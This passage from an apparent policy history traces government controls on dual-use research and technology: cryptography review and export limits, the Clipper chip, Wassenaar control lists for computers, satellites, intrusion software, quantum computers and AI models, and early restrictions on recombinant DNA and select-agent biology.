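2. Authors in those areas would send their manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as secrecy allowed.
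4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

Davida alone dissented, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that withholding results would harm research quality, and advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An NSF advisory panel called the scheme unnecessary and unprecedented.

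Sources disagree about how many researchers took part in the review scheme. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, and Landau gives 35. Both say that the NSA raised concerns about only two, and Wallerstein adds that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. Pierce wrote in 1984 that the scheme had failed, and quoted the journalist James Bamford, who said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Bamford's book came out in 1982, when the trial had barely begun. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even 35 submissions suggest that many researchers cooperated.

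The two-year trial was still running more than a decade later. A panel of the computing society ACM (1994) found that some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request, but that such requests were few and had no lasting chilling effect. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reached a similar conclusion. Neither study could count the projects people avoided for fear of review. The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal's referees before the agency had read it.

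Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and one government agency that understood their papers, few of which caused problems.

### How long secret mathematics stayed secret

Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every cryptographic idea to emerge in public, usually some years earlier. Later disclosures about two discoveries support his claim and show how long outsiders took to match them.

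GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, discovered public-key cryptography first. In 1969 James Ellis realised that two people might communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found one that was essentially RSA. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, by which time public-key methods were already protecting purchases on the web.

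The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking secret-key methods. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes through the rounds of scrambling. Differences that come out more often than chance would predict give clues to the key. IBM's designers and the NSA knew of the technique by 1974, and IBM built DES to resist it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and presented it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the DES team, explained that IBM had kept its design reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because they would have revealed the attack. So at least some of the secret changes that had worried academics made DES stronger, although the shorter key made it weaker.

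| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1969 | 1976 | about 7 years |
| Method equivalent to RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | January 1974 | November 1976 | nearly 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

These intervals probably understate how long secrets last, because a discovery that nobody has found again may still be secret. They also depend on how many people were looking, and many more academics worked on cryptography in 1990 than in 1974. But public-key cryptography stayed secret for less than a decade even though almost nobody outside the agencies was working on it. Merkle had a rough version of the idea as a student at Berkeley in 1974, five years after Ellis.

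During the sixteen years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret, an intelligence agency that knew the technique could use it against foreign codes whose designers had never heard of it. Civilian designers did not know about it either. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later used the technique to show that an attacker could break its standard version with a few thousand chosen messages.

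### The 40-bit limit

By the 1990s the main dispute was about products. American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department still treated most encryption exports as munitions. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Some limited their overseas versions to that length. Netscape, for example, offered one web browser for Americans and one with weaker encryption for everyone else.

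Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

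The government accepted that foreigners could obtain strong encryption elsewhere, but wanted to slow its spread as a standard feature of ordinary software, which would protect the communications of people who made no special effort to secure them. *Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996) reprints a statement in which the NSA called cryptographic technology vital to economic, military and foreign policy interests. Law enforcement had a different concern, that encrypted telephones would make court-approved wiretaps useless.

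### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone encrypt email with public-key cryptography. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason, so the case produced no ruling on whether posting a program online was an export.

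Printed books were exempt, and Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book in 1995. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export Schneier's textbook, including its printed source code, but would need a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. Karn sued, and a federal judge ruled for the government in 1996.

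The Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that still let the police decrypt communications. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device that used DES. In April 1993 the White House proposed that such devices instead use Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed. ACM describes how Clipper worked.

1. The two telephones agreed on an 80-bit session key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with a unique key of its own, and sent the result along with an identification number.
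3. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call, and the FBI extracted the chip's number.
4. Two government agencies, NIST and part of the Treasury, each held half of every chip's unique key. They released the halves for that chip.
5. The FBI combined the halves, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

With the chip's unique key, investigators could decrypt any other call made with the same chip. The rules required them to stop when their legal authority expired, but at first they had to erase the key by hand. The scrambling method was classified, so outside cryptographers could not test it freely. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government, and because the standard was voluntary, criminals could buy a different product.

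Almost all the written comments NIST received on the Clipper standard opposed it, according to the National Research Council, but the government adopted it in February 1994. That summer Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that users could block police access. The chip checked the access field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a program could generate random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Two callers could then hold a secure conversation while their telephones transmitted a field that was useless to investigators. Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices.

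The evidence that police needed such a system was thin at the time. In 1994 the FBI director told Congress about 91 recent court orders for surveillance that officers could not fully carry out. According to the ACM, 59 of them involved mobile phones or special calling features such as call forwarding. The FBI worried mostly about what would happen if encrypted telephones became common.

These disputes became known as the crypto wars, a name Grubbs (2026) revived in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* for the fight over AI and cryptography.

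### Bernstein and Junger

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The government argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was a working part of a machine. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations.

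Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it required people to get official permission before speaking and lacked adequate safeguards. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department rules that had replaced it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

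This decision has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as settled law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, and she dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Patel's rulings can persuade other judges but do not bind them.

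*Junger v. Daley* is a stronger precedent with a narrower result. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. He lost in the trial court in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules. It said the government had more room to regulate code than ordinary speech because code also has a practical function, and it sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new regulations. The Supreme Court never heard either case.

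### The relaxation and what remains

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, effective at the end of December. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger encryption for banks and some other industries.

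Controls loosened greatly on 14 January 2000, when companies were allowed to export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. People could also post publicly available source code online if they sent the government a copy or a link. Exporters still needed licences for some sales to foreign governments, and exports to embargoed countries remained banned.

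The United States has loosened the rules further since then, but encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list. Companies must classify their products and sometimes report them or submit them for review. Embargoes still apply, and the State Department still controls cryptographic systems for military and intelligence use. The Commerce list also covers products designed to defeat encryption, with tighter conditions on sales to foreign governments. These controls do not cover published research.

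### Why the government retreated

The court cases pressured the government to act quickly. The White House announced the relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit, and the exemption for published source code addressed the problem he had raised. But the judges had not decided whether the government could require licenses for finished products, which made up most of the trade, and the Sixth Circuit ruled only after the relaxation.

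Commercial pressure is more consistent with how the government loosened its controls. It freed retail software for export, which American companies were most eager to sell, but kept more control over sales to foreign governments, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the export rules. Online shopping also needed encryption that customers could trust, and inexpensive computers could by then break keys of the length the rules allowed.

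Foreign supply strengthened the companies' argument. A 1999 survey by George Washington University researchers found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. If foreign buyers could get strong encryption anyway, the export limit mainly cost American companies sales. The argument had been weaker in the 1970s, when there were few foreign suppliers. One of the best known, the Swiss company Crypto AG, secretly belonged to the CIA and West German intelligence, which rigged many of its machines.

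The spread of software made enforcement harder. Davida had told Congress in 1980 that microprocessors could turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine almost overnight, and PGP later confirmed how little equipment this took. But free software alone did not defeat the controls, because PGP was awkward to use and most people relied on the encryption built into their browsers. Outside the United States, this was usually 40-bit encryption for most of the 1990s.

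Commercial pressure, strengthened by foreign competition, therefore seems to best explain why the controls were relaxed, though the courts seem to have mattered most for published code. The controls had delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for years, and some of the weaknesses they caused lasted much longer. Export versions of web software had also used short public keys, often 512 bits long, and many websites kept supporting them after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using these short keys, and then break them.

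## Export lists for computers, satellites, hacking tools and AI, 1979 to 2026

The American limits on encryption were part of a larger system of export controls. Since 1950, groups of governments have agreed on common control lists, and each entry has to describe an item precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise it.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The first of these groups was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States, Canada, Britain and four other European countries set up to keep strategic goods from communist states. It worked from the US embassy in Paris and never published its lists. CoCom could approve or refuse individual sales. In an example from *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), a French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to China needed permission from CoCom as well as from France.

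The members often disagreed about how much to list. In its more confrontational years, the United States wanted to restrict anything that would significantly strengthen the Soviet economy, because the economy supported the army. Most European members wanted to restrict only technology that contributed directly to military strength. The Europeans got their way more often after 1958, and as the entries became narrower in scope, their wording grew longer.

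CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. The Arrangement has no power over individual sales. Under its founding text (1996), members act through their own national policies, so a list entry takes effect in a member country only when that country's government adopts it.

1. A government proposes a change. Defence ministries often suggest additions, while companies suggest deletions when foreign rivals can sell the same product freely.
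2. The proposal sets out the new wording and the reasons for it. The members consider whether the item is important to military capabilities, whether countries outside the group already supply it, whether anyone can control it in practice, and whether another export agreement covers it.
3. National experts negotiate the wording over several months. They handle about 60 proposals in a typical year, and some take several years.
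4. The members approve the changes by consensus at an annual meeting, usually in December.
5. Each government changes its own rules. The United States published the changes agreed in December 2022 the following October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

Requiring consensus makes sense because a rule that one major supplier ignores mostly shifts sales to that supplier. But consensus also gives every member a veto, and some governments have blocked a whole year's changes to make an unrelated political point. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on minor items. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that the 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine, updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military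 significance.

Wassenaar's drafting guidelines favour entries based on measurable characteristics and discourage entries that treat the same item differently according to its use. An official can check a laser's power more easily than a buyer's intentions. However, precise entries go out of date as technology improves, and a very detailed one can show readers how to build the item it restricts.

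### The fundamental research exclusion

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with an emphasis on design and manufacturing knowledge. This meant that export rules could apply to scientists. In 1980, the Commerce Department made the organisers of a conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to Eastern Europeans. In 1982, about 100 papers were withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected.

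The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but that open science had contributed little compared with espionage and purchases. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted. The panel thought restrictions made sense only in a narrow grey area, where a field was moving quickly from theory to application, the military use was direct, the Soviet Union would benefit soon, and no other country would supply the same information.

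On 21 September 1985 President Reagan adopted a simpler policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, which excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at a university, the government should classify the work. Otherwise it should impose no restrictions beyond those already in statutes.

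The export regulations turned this policy into the fundamental research exclusion. Technology that arises from fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may briefly check a manuscript for patentable inventions or the sponsor's own trade secrets, but the research loses the exemption if the sponsor can veto publication. The exclusion covers only information, so a professor who is free to publish a paper about a listed laser may still need a licence to ship the laser abroad.

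Because the test depends on publication, the same discovery about a listed technology can be exempt at a university but subject to licensing at a company that keeps it secret. The directive is only a presidential policy, so a later president can replace it. Officials in the Bush and Obama administrations reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010.

### Computers and the MTOPS limits

The lists measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials took the maximum number of calculations a processor could perform each second and adjusted that figure for the length of the numbers it handled. A 64-bit calculation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at three-quarters, so a machine with four 1,000-MTOPS processors scored 3,250.

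In 1994 the United States and Japan raised the threshold for treating a machine as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to close allies and none to embargoed countries. To sell to a middle tier that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, they needed a licence for machines above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 if it was military.

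These limits soon became impractical. In 1999 Apple advertised that the government classed its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer. The government raised the civilian limit for the middle tier to 12,300 MTOPS that year, then to 20,000 and 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. Between 1996 and 2002 the limit doubled about every 15 months.

In 1995 Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford had suggested setting the limit above the fastest machine that foreigners could easily get and below the slowest one that an important military task required, since a limit outside that range would not be useful. Ordinary processors kept getting faster, which raised the lower bound, and buyers could raise it further by connecting many small computers into a cluster. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2000 that this had made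 the system ineffective. But it also criticised officials for raising the limits without properly studying what foreign militaries could do with the machines released from control.

In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating the controls and paid $8.5 million over computers it had sold to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to the specialised processors in supercomputers.

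### Communications satellites

Satellites became a political issue because the rockets that launch them resemble long-range missiles. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed seconds after take-off. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, helped review the Chinese investigation and passed their findings to China without a licence. Congress responded by moving all commercial satellites and their specialised parts to the munitions list from 15 March 1999.

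The new control had no performance threshold. Satellites that relayed television and American parts in foreign satellites needed the same kind of licence as a weapon. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began selling a satellite that it described as free of American parts and that customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. This suggested the American rules had created a market for substitutes. But in 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports that included components for such satellites, so Europe had been less independent of American technology than the advertising implied.

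The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, reported that the US share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Estimates based on manufacturing revenue showed a smaller fall, from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40%. Manufacturers said the munitions rules caused delays and uncertainty that drove customers away.

The fall in market share alone does not show how much damage the rules did. The trade group's comparison begins four years before the rules changed. Demand for communications satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers were improving. Operators typically order only a couple of dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts can change a country's share considerably. A US government survey of companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost sales to export controls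 between 2003 and 2006, a small part of the space industry's revenue. Those losses probably hurt small suppliers more, because they had fewer staff to handle licences.

In 2012 the State and Defense Departments advised that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress agreed in January 2013, and the government moved most of them to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Some satellites with military or intelligence uses stayed on the munitions list, including those with telescopes more than 0.35 metres wide, a limit that the government raised to 0.5 metres in 2017. The effective ban on sales to China and on launches from there also remained.

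### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to restrict tools for breaking into computers. Journalists and human rights groups had found that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware that repressive governments used against dissidents. Britain proposed an entry on "intrusion software", and France proposed one on systems that monitor internet traffic.

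Under the definition, intrusion software had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and it also had to extract or change data, or alter a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The entry restricted the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

This wording accurately described offensive work, but also a good deal of defensive work. To show that a flaw is real, a security researcher may write a program that bypasses a computer's protections and makes it run a harmless command, then explain the method to the manufacturer, which may be abroad or employ foreigners. Wassenaar's preference for entries that ignore purpose had worked reasonably well for lasers, but the tools used by attackers and testers differed mainly in purpose.

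The US Commerce Department published its draft in May 2015. It would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada, and officials would generally have refused licences for products that included undisclosed flaws. Under the deemed export rule, a conversation between colleagues in one American office could have required a licence. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and did not adopt the draft.

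The main argument for the control was that governments had no other easy way to stop spyware companies from supplying abusive customers. But the entry did little to restrain Hacking Team, because Italy, which had adopted it under EU law, granted the company a broad export licence. The authorities revoked the licence in 2016, after hackers had published the company's internal files and customer list.

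In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the entry to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The rule allows most exports without a licence, but still restricts sales to many foreign government customers and any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will attack systems without authorisation. Over eight years, the American version of the entry had changed from a control on tools that perform a particular task to one based largely on who uses them and why.

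### Quantum computers

A sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, so governments began restricting exports of quantum computers before anyone had built one that could do this. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it difficult to add important technology to the Wassenaar list, so Britain, France, Spain, Canada and other countries adopted similar limits separately. The United States followed in September 2024. Its rule allowed many exports without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

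The limits are based on the number of working qubits, the units that store quantum information, and on how often a basic operation on two qubits goes wrong. The error rate matters because errors accumulate and ruin a long calculation. A machine with more qubits can have a higher error rate and still need a licence.

| Working physical qubits | Licence needed if the two-qubit error rate is at or below |
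|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any rate |

Governments did not publish the reasoning behind the 34-qubit starting point. A quantum machine of that size is far too small to threaten encryption, and an ordinary computer can still simulate it by storing 2³⁴ numbers, about 17 billion, which takes roughly 275 gigabytes of memory. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed. The starting point may therefore be a guess at when quantum machines would become hard to simulate on ordinary computers.

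Fixed thresholds also produce odd results for machines close to them. In November 2025 Quantinuum introduced Helios, a quantum computer with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%. Two more qubits at the same error rate would have brought it under the controls for 100-qubit machines, but with 98 qubits its error rate would have had to be about eight times lower for controls to apply. Makers of quantum computers may soon face the problem that made MTOPS unworkable, although quantum computers are not yet widely sold or easy to assemble from available parts.

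### American controls on AI, 2018 to 2025

In August 2018 the Export Control Reform Act required the US government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing each technology, whether a control would slow its spread, and how the control would affect American research. In November the Commerce Department asked for comments on a list of 14 broad fields. The AI entry included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition and language processing, which covered much of the subject. The act controlled no specific model, task or user, and the department never turned the list into a general control on AI.

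The first specific AI control, in January 2020, was much narrower. It applied to software for one task, training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. It covered only programs that had a graphical interface in which a user marked examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and that adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation before training the network. Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence. The department introduced the control as a temporary measure while it sought agreement from other countries, and then extended it several times.

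In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed to control the models themselves. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run a copy. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in four months if each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could have moved such weights fairly freely, but most others would have needed licences that officials intended to refuse.

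The rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one. The limit could therefore rise automatically as open models improved, whereas officials had to change the regulations to raise the MTOPS limits. But training operations are an imperfect measure of ability. Developers can improve a model with better data and methods, or by letting it work longer on each answer, without adding many training operations.

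The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply. It said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries in the lower tiers. Those objections applied mainly to the limits on chip exports, which affected far more trade than the limits on weights. The withdrawal also removed the control on weights before anyone could learn whether it worked.

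The US government later also used its export powers to restrict who could use AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

### China's October 2026 draft

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In July 2025 it added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed 40 more entries, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power.

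The draft would ban the export of technologies including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to the commerce ministry's explanation in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would require a licence. Both entries define the controlled technology by the task it performs, and the second covers a task that defenders carry out as much as attackers do.

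Other entries control models. The draft bans exports of the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). In the restricted category, a model's core technology needs a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world (荣, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026).

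The first condition uses almost the same number as the American rule of 2025. The third is unusual because it uses a ranking, which changes as the field advances, so officials never have to raise a threshold. But a competitor's release could move a model into or out of the top ten even if the model's own abilities have not changed.

The draft also covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. A system requires a licence if it can split a job into at least 20 steps (with 80% accuracy in dividing the work and 90% success in completing each part), coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time. The ban covers high-performing agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

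The draft has separate entries for chip designs and computing clusters. The chip entry covers designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer, which Rong (荣) calls a fairly low bar, and the cluster entry covers systems with at least 10,000 accelerator chips. Companies could still sell finished chips, because the draft restricts only the designs and the knowledge needed to make them.

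The rule's effect on Chinese models would depend heavily on whether their makers have published them. 荣 puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 above the two-trillion-parameter line. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt because they are already in the public domain, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the line. It would still be covered as a top-ten model if DeepSeek had not already published its weights. The ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source releases.

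Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry counts these as services and treats an export as a transfer of the technology itself, such as installing a restricted model on a foreign company's servers. This distinction protects a model's commercial secrets better than it prevents misuse, since a foreign hacker can use a model without having a copy. Beijing may still want more control over such access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) repeats a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreigners' use of the most advanced Chinese models.

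Meta's attempt to buy the developer of Manus, an AI agent created in China, helps explain the concern about ownership. In 2025 the developer moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Under the draft's temporary rules, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let its owner come under foreign control.

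Registration began on the day of the announcement and applies until the final catalogue takes effect. Public comments closed on 15 November. Companies decide for themselves whether a transfer falls within the rules. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

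## Restrictions on biological research, 1974 to 2026

Officials cannot measure the danger of a biology experiment the way they can measure a computer's speed or count a quantum machine's qubits. The first rules for biologists aimed to prevent accidents. Later rules controlled who could hold certain organisms, and eventually rules restricted experiments based on what they might produce, whatever organism they used.

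### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to splice DNA from one organism into another, and many laboratories could soon make this "recombinant DNA".

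In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories in the West complied. Berg's group had some advantages over Leo Szilard, who had failed to get a similar agreement among physicists in 1939. They were leaders of their field, they asked for a delay in experiments rather than secrecy, and no war was approaching.

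About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

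The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. They were binding only on institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend them to companies and passed none.

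The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be made to cause epidemics. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up an animal gene often could not use it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested the original fear directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

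NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by 1982 most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. The change came partly from evidence and partly from pressure by researchers and the new biotechnology companies. Scientists could test for the feared accident safely and on a small scale, which is rare among the dangers that dual-use rules address.

NIH still enforces a version of the guidelines. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The policy would extend the rules to natural disease agents, toxins and prions.

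### The select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents, and regulate shipments of them. The first list had a few dozen entries, including anthrax, plague and Ebola.

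The 1996 law did not require a laboratory to register if it already held anthrax and never shipped it, so officials had no full record of who had it. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores sent in the mail killed five people. Congress then barred several groups of people from possessing select agents, including those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the government said sponsored terrorism. A June 2002 law required laboratories to register the select agents they held and the FBI to screen everyone with access to them.

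Screening works best against outsiders, but the FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the spores. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

The list also did little to restrict research methods. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the programme covers only possession, use and transfer. Still, the United States has no general law on laboratory safety, and the programme partly fills that gap. Its rules are among the few in the country that apply to privately funded biologists.

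### Mousepox and the Fink report

In early 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed normally resistant mice, including some that had been vaccinated. They had altered the virus in the hope of making pest mice infertile. Mousepox does not infect people and was not a select agent, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that the same change might defeat the smallpox vaccine.

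A National Research Council committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, published its response in 2004 as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It proposed that universities review seven kinds of experiment before the work began, and it left publication decisions to scientists and journals. The list described the experiments by their results, so it could apply to an organism that nobody had thought to restrict. The US policy of July 2026 includes most of the same results but attaches a much heavier consequence to them.

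| Fink report, 2004: review first | US policy, 2026: no federal funding if serious harm could follow |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Give resistance to useful drugs | Give resistance to preventive measures or treatments |
| Help an agent evade detection | Help an agent evade detection |
| Make an agent more virulent, or a harmless one virulent | Increase an agent's harmful effects, which includes creating mirror organisms |
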